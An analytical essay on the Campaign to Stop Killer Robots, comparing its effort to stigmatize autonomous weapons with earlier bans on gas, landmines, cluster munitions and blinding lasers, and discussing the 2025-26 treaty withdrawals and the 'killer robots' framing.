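# The campaign against lethal autonomous weapons as a test of whether AI can be stigmatized

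## What autonomous weapons are and how a weapon becomes stigmatized

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has tried to make such weapons morally unacceptable and then illegal. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, but as of December 2026 they still have no mandate to negotiate a ban. This does not settle whether the Campaign has failed, because its members also wanted to attach a stigma to these weapons, and a weapon can be stigmatized without being illegal. A stigma is a mark of disgrace that lowers the standing of any actor that has or uses the weapon. The Campaign is one of the longest-running attempts to stigmatize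 a use of artificial intelligence.

### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. Diplomats call selecting and attacking the critical functions. A machine that takes off, navigates and keeps formation by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses what to hit and orders the strike. The US Department of Defense uses much the same definition (Bode and Huelss, 2018, *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*).

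The crew of a remotely piloted drone, such as the American Reaper, sit far away, watch the video, pick a target and fire. In a 2018 report on the law and morality of autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch classed armed drones as permissible because a human makes the final decision in each attack.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on its ships since 1980, is harder to classify. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile, identifies it as a threat from its speed and course, and opens fire within seconds. A sailor turns this mode on and can turn it off, but does not select the target. The definition, read literally, covers the Phalanx, but few people object to the gun because it fires mostly at objects rather than people, close to a crewed ship and for a short time.

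The Harpy, an Israeli weapon of the 1990s, goes further. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it picks up the signal of an enemy radar and then dives into it. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or checks what is next to it. Bode and Huelss note that the manufacturer of its successor, the Harop, advertises an ability to search for, identify and attack targets as an autonomous platform, and that media reports say Azerbaijan used one in a deadly attack on a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Such systems often have several modes. South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun with heat and motion sensors on the border with the North, could in theory find and shoot a person unaided, though it is unclear how easily its operators could switch it to that mode. The same machine can therefore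 be an autonomous weapon in one mode and a remote-controlled one in another, and an observer cannot tell from the outside which mode it is in.

People in the field describe degrees of autonomy in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must act before the weapon fires; a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene; with the human "out of the loop", the weapon proceeds alone. These categories are crude, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished five levels of human supervision, from a person who deliberates about a specific target down to a program that selects the target and gives a person limited time to veto it. Someone with a few seconds to object is formally on the loop but may have no real choice. This problem gave rise to the phrase "meaningful human control", the requirement that a person understands, and can decide on, each use of force, though its exact content is disputed.

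Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon of the time came close to doing. Bode and Huelss object that this definition arguably leaves out the problems posed by the weapons that armies will have in the near term. A government using such a definition could in good conscience condemn autonomous weapons while continuing to buy weapons like the Harpy.

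### The start of the Campaign

Individual scholars had called for a ban since at least 2004. In 2009 Sharkey and three colleagues, a physicist and two philosophers, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which proposed a prohibition at a meeting in Berlin the next year. In April 2012 Article 36, a British organization, became the first NGO to suggest an outright ban. That November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a full-length case for a preventive ban, one agreed before a weapon is in wide use.

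The political scientist Charli Carpenter set out most of this history on the blog Duck of Minerva the day the report appeared. She thought the report was a turning point, mainly because of who had published it. Her research on weapons campaigns had found that whether Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross were involved best explained which causes became prominent.

Sources disagree on whether the Campaign began in 2012 or 2013, and either date is defensible. Mary Wareham, its coordinator, wrote in Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), a handbook for activists, that Human Rights Watch, the robot arms control committee and five other NGOs founded it in October 2012. The public launch followed in April 2013. Barbé and Badell write in *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the steering committee later included Amnesty International, Mines Action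 Canada, the Dutch peace group PAX and the Pugwash Conferences. Several of these groups had worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and Barbé and Badell report the view that the Campaign could not have got its issue onto the agenda without that experience and those contacts. Wareham described the goal as a preemptive ban on development, production and use, or, stated positively, as keeping meaningful human control over the use of force.

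*Losing Humanity* based its case mainly on protecting civilians. It argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from an attacker, because this requires understanding intentions. One reader replied under Carpenter's post that this was a weak foundation. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but it does not require armies to minimize civilian deaths. The reader also doubted that anyone could know what a machine will never be able to do, and thought it better to argue that people have a right not to be killed on the decision of a machine. Carpenter defended the focus on civilians as a tactic. She said campaigners lead with the part of an argument most likely to move the audience they need, which for lawyers and soldiers was the protection of civilians. This may well have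 been the right political choice in 2012, but the progress of AI since then has made the reader's objection much stronger.

Some advocates of AI safety saw the campaign as a rehearsal for governing advanced AI, since it asked rival powers to give up a militarily attractive use of AI before it had spread. Agreeing on a limit would give governments a precedent and some practice for harder cases, and even a failure to agree would be useful to learn about early.

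### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Scholars who study how weapons become stigmatized have worked mostly on gas and the atom bomb. The political scientist Richard Price wrote in Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that he did not think dying from chemical weapons was necessarily more horrible than dying from other weapons, all of which are awful, though he wanted the taboo upheld. (A taboo here is a norm so strong that people barely consider breaking it, even when doing so would be useful.) He had searched diaries and novels of the First World War for a special dread of gas, but he recalled in an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line* that what stood out to him in *All Quiet on the Western Front* was the tanks. Something other than the effects of gas may therefore explain its stigma.

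Price's explanation is historical, and accident plays a large part in it. In their 1996 chapter *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald trace this history to the Hague conference of 1899, where delegates banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had such shells, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban did not matter. Germany still used gas in the First World War, and its enemies followed. After the war, chemical manufacturers and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. The alarm they raised unintentionally fed demands for prohibition. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on first use against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. Delegates could accept it because it seemed only to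 repeat earlier promises. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald think the later bans would probably have failed without the one from 1899.

Nearly everyone expected gas to be used in World War II, but the main armies did not use it against each other on the battlefield. The usual explanation is that fear of retaliation in kind deterred each side. Price and Tannenwald accept that this was part of the reason, but they point out that the United States did not gas Japanese troops dug into caves on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been extremely effective and where, by their account, there was no threat of retaliation. They also ask why leaders dreaded gas more than the incendiary raids they carried out and suffered. Their answer is that decades of treaties and denunciations had already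 set gas apart. They add that the taboo was tied to the idea of "civilized" warfare and protected some people better than others. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were used before they were stigmatized. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which continued a firebombing campaign that had already destroyed much of urban Japan. Revulsion grew later, with the hydrogen bomb. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation of why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. For about ten years the United States had a virtual monopoly and little reason to fear retaliation, yet it did not use the bomb in crises in Berlin, Korea and Indochina. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, described a revulsion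 that had come to cover all nuclear weapons, including the small battlefield ones that some American officials once thought usable. She attributed it to a grassroots antinuclear movement, the efforts of states without nuclear weapons, and Cold War power politics.

A sceptic can argue that the norm against using nuclear weapons was never tested, because the United States never faced a case in which its vital interests were at stake. Price and Tannenwald grant that this may be true, but they emphasize that American leaders considered using the bomb in lesser crises, where the idea would now seem outrageous. That is good evidence that attitudes changed, though weaker evidence that those attitudes restrained leaders. The debate continues, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes a second wave of research in which scholars use survey experiments and wargames to test moral explanations against deterrence.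 If fear of annihilation was the main restraint, the nuclear case has little to teach campaigners against weapons that don't threaten annihilation.

### How a norm spreads

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) drew a general pattern from cases like these. A norm is a shared expectation about how states or people should behave, whether or not it is law, and in their model it passes through three stages. The first is emergence, when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong convictions and an organization to work from, try to persuade governments one by one. If they persuade enough of them, a cascade begins, and other governments adopt the norm without much pressure at home because they want to be seen as legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. The last stage is internalization, when nobody argues about the norm any more.

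A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. In the cases Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed, it rarely came before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Their best example is women's suffrage, which twenty states, about a third of those then existing, had adopted by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention. Some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink present the threshold as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens. They add that a cascade needs at least some, though not all, of the "critical" states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

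The count for autonomous weapons depends on what qualifies as adopting the norm. By July 2018, according to Human Rights Watch, 26 states supported a preemptive ban, far below a third of the UN's 193 members. But more than 100, well above a third, had called for some kind of legally binding instrument. Barbé and Badell, writing in 2019, still placed the norm in the stage of emergence. The condition about critical states supports their view, since Bode and Huelss observe that none of the 22 governments that backed a ban in late 2017 was a major developer of the technology.

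Norm entrepreneurs usually attach a new norm to one that people already accept, which scholars call grafting. The norm against gas drew support from an older prohibition on poison, and each ban on gas drew support from the one before. But campaigners have to make the link themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of campaigners who made no progress against "female circumcision", a name that invited comparison with an accepted practice for boys, and who did better once they spoke of genital mutilation and violence against women. The Campaign appeals to the Martens Clause, first written in 1899, which places people whom no specific treaty protects under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon without compassion or judgment violates both. Lawyers disagree on whether the clause is an independent source of law or only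 a guide to interpretation, so the appeal to it may be stronger as a moral argument than as a legal one.

Price thought that a weapon's intrinsic qualities have very little to do with whether it becomes stigmatized. Other scholars whom Finnemore and Sikkink discuss hold that norms spread best when they forbid bodily harm to innocent people and when the chain from cause to harm is short. If the second view is right, opponents of autonomous weapons have a harder task than opponents of gas. They object to a machine choosing the target, but a bullet does the same damage whoever or whatever made the choice.

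Norms can also develop in a weapon's favor, without any debate. Bode and Huelss fault the standard model for looking only at public deliberation. They argue that armies establish what counts as normal use of a weapon by developing, testing and using it, and that efficient uses can come to be seen as proper. Their example is the armed drone, whose use became routine while its legal position remained contested. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and targets deemed a threat. On this view, a campaign for a preventive ban has to succeed before military practice makes autonomous weapons seem normal.

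### What a stigmatized state can do

The model of cascades makes the shamed state look rather passive. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, borrowed from the sociologist Erving Goffman to correct this. Imposing a stigma, in her account, involves labeling an actor, tying the label to a stereotype, separating "them" from "us", and finally taking away status. Many attempts stop at the label. And the target can respond in three ways:

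- It can accept the stigma and try to become normal, as West Germany did after Nazism.
- It can reject it, agreeing that the thing is shameful but denying that the description fits. Austria is her example.
- It can reverse it and wear the label with pride, as Cuba did, so that the accusers come to look like the offenders.

Which of these responses a state chooses depends on whether it shares the norm behind the accusation and on how powerful it is, since very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming altogether. The states developing autonomous weapons include the strongest in the world. Because "autonomous" is vague, a government can also easily reject the accusation by saying that its own weapon keeps a human somewhere in the loop.

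### Stigma without law, and law without stigma

Counting signatures on a treaty is a poor way to find out whether a weapon is stigmatized. The Hague conference of 1899 is a natural experiment, because it banned both gas shells and, for five years, the dropping of explosives from balloons. Bombing from the air still became an ordinary part of war. Price told BackStory that the public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The two bans thus had opposite fates, although even the gas ban did not stop anyone from using gas in 1915. Stigma can also precede a ban. The revulsion at nuclear weapons that Tannenwald describes was decades old before any treaty banned them outright, in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Law still helps, because it defines what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for punishing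 one.

Conduct is better evidence, and four signs in it suggest stigma. The first is that actors hide the weapon or make excuses for it. In the First World War Germany openly defended gas as no crueler than blowing men apart with artillery. Iraq, which used gas against Iran in the 1980s, did not admit it until the last year of the war, and then said that it supported the general rule against gas and had acted in self-defense. Finnemore and Sikkink also read American explanations of why landmines were needed in Korea as evidence of a norm, because without one there would be nothing to explain. Excuses are better evidence than secrecy, which proves little alone because armies also hide weapons they are proud of.

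Makers or users should also face consequences, such as sanctions, lost contracts or lost standing. Adler-Nissen gives the Corruption Perceptions Index as an example of a label that falls short of stigma. The index ranks countries and affects how much aid they get, but does not by itself make any of them an outcast. The consequences also have to result from the weapon itself, because a state that invades its neighbor will face sanctions whatever weapons it uses.

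Some states refuse to join a treaty but change their behavior anyway. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975. Yet Price recounts that when American officers asked for money for gas warfare, President Roosevelt thought the country was not supposed to use such weapons, and the officers did not get the money. The army was then too poorly equipped to start a gas war, and the Germans believed they were too.

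The hardest sign of stigma to find is continued rejection of a weapon despite evidence that it is useful. An old realist maxim holds that states ban only useless weapons, and a government that gives up a weapon it never wanted hasn't shown that the weapon is stigmatized. This is why Price and Tannenwald's argument relies so heavily on the Pacific caves. Advocates of autonomous weapons expect them to save soldiers' lives, react faster than people can, and be free of the fear and anger that get civilians killed. Human Rights Watch lists these benefits but judges that the risks outweigh them. It made that judgment in 2018, before armies had tried such weapons in a large war.

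## Earlier bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Between 1995 and 2008, governments outlawed blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots borrowed much of its strategy from the campaigns behind these bans. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines and judged that it had followed its predecessors too closely.

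### Blinding lasers

From the mid-1960s, about thirty countries were interested in military uses of lasers. A laser beam is silent, travels at the speed of light and needs no ammunition. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a strong enough beam can disable a tank by destroying its optical sensors. It can also blind the crew. Some people considered this an advantage because it meant soldiers would be blinded rather than killed.

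The first attempt to ban blinding lasers, in the 1970s, failed. Diplomats treated lasers as a weapon of the future, and napalm, which had already done terrible damage, seemed more urgent. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, and three years later the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took up the issue. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of blinding, rather than shaming governments or trying to rouse the public. The experts backed a ban, arguing that the injury is sudden and permanent and that no prosthesis can make up for it. The weapon was new, but everybody could imagine being blind, and gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War, so the argument was an effective answer to the claim that blinding is better than killing.

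The United States first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then adopted its own policy against using them and became a leading supporter of a ban. Governments still disagreed about its scope. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons built to cause permanent blindness. In a closed meeting, negotiators chose the American version, and CCW members adopted it in October 1995 as the convention's fourth protocol. It banned weapons that had barely reached the battlefield and let armies keep lasers for finding ranges, guiding bombs and attacking sensors, even though these might sometimes blind someone by accident.

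Rosert and Sauer call the ban on blinding lasers the only ban on a weapon ever negotiated inside the CCW. Unusually, it protects soldiers, because it is based on the rule against unnecessary suffering rather than on danger to civilians. It shows that a preventive ban can be adopted under the consensus rule, which lets any party block a decision. But this ban had American support, was negotiated on American terms, and required giving up little of military value. It is therefore weak evidence against the view that states ban only useless weapons.

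### Landmines and cluster munitions

Landmines were harder to ban because armies everywhere already used them. People had called mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but gradually came to accept them. By the 1980s mines were legal and known as defensive weapons, and most soldiers considered them indispensable.

Opponents of mines began by collecting evidence. The ICRC and two smaller organizations, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, published figures from field hospitals showing that the problem was much larger than anyone had known. Photographs showed people who had lost limbs. Campaigners described fields that nobody could farm and families that had to support a disabled survivor. They compared mines to weapons of mass destruction because both kill indiscriminately. Other studies argued that mines had a negligible effect on the outcome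 of wars. Rosert and Sauer cite research that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims despite data to the contrary.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, founded in 1992, soon included more than a thousand organizations. It praised some governments and shamed others in published lists, and Princess Diana publicly supported it. Yet when CCW members reviewed their rules on mines in 1995 and 1996, they agreed only on restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then launched separate negotiations, known as the Ottawa process. Unlike in the CCW, a two-thirds majority could decide, and only governments that supported a ban had a full vote. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part but tried to weaken the text. After fourteen months, in December 1997, governments signed a treaty that forbids the use, production, stockpiling and transfer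 of antipersonnel mines.

Opponents of cluster munitions built on this success. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill people years later. Campaigners therefore called them "de facto landmines", a clear case of grafting. The CCW again reached no agreement, and only 25 states supported a declaration that Sweden presented there. When Norway invited governments to Oslo to negotiate a ban, some feared that too few would come. But several middle-sized European powers joined, and the negotiators adopted a treaty in 2008.

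The landmine treaty also seems to have influenced states that never joined it. The United States argued that it still needed mines in Korea. But Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that after the treaty it made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to anyone until 2024. It also spent more than any other country on clearing them. A stigma could explain this conduct, although most of the enemies it fought in those years were insurgents, against whom minefields are of limited use. The United States showed less restraint with cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch, in *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025), counted at least seven American transfers of them to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. According to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 17 countries still produce them or reserve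 the right to.

### What autonomous weapons share with these cases

Rosert and Sauer divide a campaign's strategy into how it presents the issue, whom it enlists, and the forum where it seeks a rule. The Campaign compares well in whom it has enlisted. It won over Human Rights Watch, whose support had mattered for both earlier bans, and the ICRC was moving toward demanding new law. By May 2020 the Campaign had 160 member organizations in 66 countries. Its experts briefed diplomats regularly, and governments credited it with getting the subject onto the UN's agenda.

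Most of the difficulty in campaigning against autonomous weapons comes from the weapons themselves. Anyone can understand "mines maim civilians" or "blinding is cruel", but opponents of autonomous weapons have no equally concrete message. The name "killer robots" also makes the subject sound like science fiction, which is how lasers sounded in the 1970s.

A landmine is also easy to recognize, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Rosert and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons are not really a category of weapon. This makes it hard for lawyers to write a definition, and it may be a worse problem for campaigners, because stigma depends on a clear distinction between forbidden weapons and all others.

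Unlike mines and lasers, autonomous weapons do not leave a characteristic injury. In 2020 there were no well-known photographs of victims and no hospital statistics. A lack of victims does not by itself prevent a ban, since the laser ban passed with hardly any. But experts on lasers could describe exactly what victims would suffer, and critics of autonomous weapons cannot.

The legal argument against autonomous weapons is also weaker. The landmine ban drew on the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the laser ban on the rule against unnecessary suffering. Using an autonomous weapon doesn't necessarily break either rule, and even opponents concede that an army could sometimes use one lawfully. It does violate the requirement of meaningful human control, but that requirement was not yet binding law.

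Finally, no government had taken the lead on autonomous weapons the way Sweden and France had on lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. In 2020 Canada and Norway were fairly quiet on the issue, and the 30 CCW parties that supported a ban came mainly from the Global South. Austria was the only EU member among them. Rosert and Sauer thought it too early to repeat the Ottawa process, partly because governments had largely agreed on the need for a landmine ban before they left the CCW.

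Both of the earlier cases that Rosert and Sauer study in detail ended in a ban, so neither can show what makes a campaign fail. They acknowledge that they cannot rank the components or say which combination is enough. Because they compare strategies, they also pay less attention to what armies stood to lose. Autonomous weapons react fast and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and no wording of the campaign's message would remove those advantages. If the earlier bans happened because armies had little to lose by complying, better strategy would not help the Campaign much.

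### Rosert and Sauer's three recommendations

Their first recommendation is to argue from human dignity, as Rosert and Sauer had done in 2019 in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They agreed that machines of the time could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, but saw two problems with building a campaign on that point. Better technology might remove the objection. The argument also implies that killing soldiers with such weapons is acceptable. Governments that accepted it might settle for restricting autonomous weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas.

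The argument from dignity holds that a machine reduces the person it kills to a data point, because it does not understand what taking a life means. On this view, such killing is wrong whether the victim is a civilian or a soldier, and however accurate the machine becomes. A reader made much the same point in a 2012 comment on Carpenter's post.

Some critics reply that a dead person is equally dead whoever made the decision. Rosert and Sauer answer that a death no human decided on is arbitrary, which matters to the person dying. They think it matters even more to the society doing the killing, which could wage war without anyone having a death on their conscience. This second answer is more persuasive, but it is a prediction about how societies will behave, and long-range missiles have already put great distance between killer and victim. Critics also complain that dignity has no agreed definition.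 Rosert and Sauer answer this well by pointing out that the law of war already relies on vague ideas such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering.

Rosert and Sauer's second recommendation is to require human control instead of banning a category of weapons. A government would have to keep meaningful human control over all its weapons, and nobody would need to decide whether a particular sentry gun counts as autonomous. The disagreement would shift to what "meaningful" means. Such a rule might make a treaty easier to write, but it might also make the weapons harder to stigmatize, a drawback that Rosert and Sauer do not discuss. They say that stigma needs a bright line, and it is easier to feel revulsion at an object than at inadequate supervision.

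Third, they would contest the consensus rule. Consensus is a tradition in Geneva that the convention does not strictly require, so the parties could in theory adopt a protocol by majority vote, which would stop one government from blocking everyone else. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and the military powers could refuse to join, as they did with the landmine treaty.

The Campaign adopted the second recommendation most clearly, and had started to do so before the 2020 article came out. Its 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty already included a positive obligation to keep human control. The Campaign's material had mentioned dignity for years, though in 2019 it still put the protection of civilians first. The Campaign was leaning away from the article's advice on the consensus rule. Frustrated with the slow talks, it had begun to speak publicly of leaving the CCW, a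 step Rosert and Sauer thought premature.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The landmine treaty looked like a lasting success when Rosert and Sauer wrote that scholars considered it one of the most effective arms control agreements. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 later put the treaty under much greater strain.

On March 6, 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. The ICRC called the withdrawal unprecedented in *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*. Less than two years earlier, Lithuania had joined the other members in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", according to Just Security's *Lithuania Leaving Cluster Munition Treaty*. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal, according to Human Rights Watch. In *Lithuania's withdrawal from the CCM* (2024), Lex International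 had predicted that the decision would not be fatal to the treaty but might encourage states to leave other disarmament treaties.

The *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence in March 2025, recommended leaving the landmine treaty. The ministers wrote that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed in April. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic exits took effect in December 2025 and those of Finland and Poland in early 2026. Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this either.

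Human Rights Watch, in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), said that the exits put civilians at risk unnecessarily, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal. The treaty's other members were milder. At their annual meeting in December 2025, Abramson reports, they rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty but expressed only "regret" over the withdrawals, and some delegations acknowledged the security concerns behind them. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. If stigma means a loss of standing, the five states lost little. They remained respected members of NATO and the EU, and many of their allies shared their fear of Russia.

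### American landmine policy

American restraint weakened under presidents of both parties. In June 2022 Joe Biden committed the United States not to develop, produce or acquire antipersonnel mines, but in November 2024 he agreed to send some to Ukraine. According to the Stimson Center, he approved a second batch twelve days later.

Defense secretary Pete Hegseth went much further in a memo of December 2, 2025, the US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (2025). He cancelled the Pentagon's rules under Biden's policy, dropped all geographic limits and let regional commanders decide when to use mines. He praised mines as a "force multiplier" that lets a smaller force hold off a larger one. But he kept the ban on "persistent" mines, which stay dangerous indefinitely. American mines must still destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup mechanism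 that deactivates them. The landmine treaty makes no exception for such mines. In Adler-Nissen's terms, Hegseth rejects the stigma, because he accepts that some mines are unacceptable but denies that American ones are among them.

Hegseth wanted a permanent policy within 90 days. A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), was still asking him what the policy was. The letter responded to images from March 2026 that appeared to show American mines near Iranian villages. CBS News could not verify the images, but reported that three weapons experts had identified the mines as BLU-91/Bs, and that no other party to the war was known to have the system that scatters them. US Central Command declined to comment. BLU-91/Bs are anti-vehicle mines, which the landmine treaty does not cover, but the same system can also drop antipersonnel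 mines, and Human Rights Watch asked whether it had done so.

That same month, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel and called them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch, in *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), pointed out that this contradicted American policy and wondered whether the military was changing its position. It seems at least as likely that Cooper was choosing the most damaging words for an enemy's weapon. Even so, he evidently expected his audience to find cluster munitions shameful, which is some evidence that the stigma has spread beyond the treaty's members.

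### The states that stayed

Defenders of the treaties reply that nearly all the other members remain. The landmine treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined as the five withdrew. Vanuatu's accession brought the cluster munitions treaty back up to 112 members.

Membership figures are a weak measure of conduct, however, and recent conduct has been poor. ABC News, summarizing the annual *Landmine Monitor*, lists new use of antipersonnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84 per cent of them were civilians. The increase came mostly from Myanmar's civil war and from Syrians returning to mined land, not from the withdrawals. None of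 the five states that left the treaty is on the list of new users, although Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to manufacture millions of mines.

Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed in the landmine treaty. Most of the states that remain have no comparable neighbor, so they give up less by staying. The five that left had also joined fairly late. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) dates the Baltic states' entry to between 2003 and 2005, and Finland's, followed by Poland's, to 2012. The norm may never have become firmly established in these countries, although Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia had been members for about twenty years when they left, all within four years of the invasion of Ukraine.

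## The name "killer robots" and public opinion

Opponents of landmines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs, but the Campaign had no victims to photograph, so more depended on its name. The political scientists Young and Carpenter wrote for Good Authority that campaigners say "killer robots" to draw public attention to a complex issue. The name gives anyone a way to picture a dispute about sensors, software and command procedures. It also contains a judgment, because "killer" usually refers to a murderer and rarely to a weapon.

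Most people's idea of killer robots came from films, which made it easy for opponents to dismiss the fear of them as exaggerated. Carpenter, who had studied the Campaign's use of science fiction for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), listed several such replies on Duck of Minerva. A technology writer for NBC News asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" might hold back machines that could save lives. At a conference, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who favors autonomous weapons, said that the Campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Another speaker, Nils Melzer of the Geneva Center for Security Policy, began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*.

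In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, offered a more plausible picture in *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It opens with an executive onstage presenting a drone small enough to sit in his hand. The drone recognizes a face, flies at it and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and students, and nobody can find out who sent them. Russell appears at the end and says that engineers would only have to combine and miniaturize existing technology. The Campaign showed the film in Geneva that month, during the expert group's first meeting.

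The machines in *Slaughterbots* obey their owners rather than rebel, and the danger is that killing has become cheap and anonymous. The film also gave its audience victims to care about, which the real weapons had not yet done. But its attackers are unknown, and a treaty between states would restrain them only indirectly, by making the drones harder to get. Because the film is fiction set in the future, opponents could also dismiss it as easily as they had dismissed the Terminator.

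### Whether the stigma backfired

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that the Campaign succeeded in alarming people and that this success hindered a ban. By their count, it had won over almost two hundred organizations, thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates. After ten years there was still no treaty, while the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each taken much less than a decade. Solovyeva and Hynek call the problem "over-securitization". Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to people's safety, and they think more alarm about autonomous weapons did not bring more progress.

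They describe two mechanisms that won the Campaign support. Through "hybridization" the Campaign put quite different technologies under one name, so that more groups found something to oppose. Through "grafting" it drew on science fiction and older law to deepen the sense of danger. But the public ended up with a distorted idea of the weapons, and governments that did not want a ban could dismiss the whole subject.

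Solovyeva and Hynek sort weapons on two scales to show what the name "killer robots" blurs. They look at how much of an attack the machine carries out by itself, and whether it follows a script or can learn and adapt. A landmine explodes without an operator, but its script is purely mechanical, triggered when someone steps on it. The Harpy finds its own target, a radar, within parameters that people set in advance. The Patriot air defense system also follows a script. They count a weapon as autonomous only if it can "select" a human being, "decide" to attack and do so without a person. By this definition, most of the weapons that come up in the debate are not killer robots.

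They do not oppose a ban, and they admit that the Campaign faced a dilemma, since a balanced account of the technology would have taken away its sense of urgency. They suggest a more expert debate that aims for whatever minimum governments can agree on.

Arkin and Melzer are good evidence that opponents used the imagery to belittle the Campaign. But Solovyeva and Hynek's definition has the same weakness as Britain's old one. If the Harpy is exempt because people wrote its script, so are many weapons that armies are likely to buy.

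They also count the laser ban as a success of strong stigmatization, which is doubtful because the ban grew out of the Red Cross's quiet work with experts. The case therefore supports their advice more than their premise.

The larger difficulty is showing that the name affected the outcome. Solovyeva and Hynek study one campaign with one name, and the governments that resisted a treaty had military reasons to do so whatever the campaign was called. In 2013 Carpenter ran the nearest thing to a controlled test, asking 500 Americans about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference to their opinions, and neither did calling the movement the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots rather than a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. With groups of 500, a difference of less than about six percentage points is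 hard to tell from chance, so the name may have had a small effect in either direction. But it evidently did not create the public's dislike of these weapons or make ordinary people laugh at the subject. Diplomats, whom Carpenter did not test, may have reacted differently.

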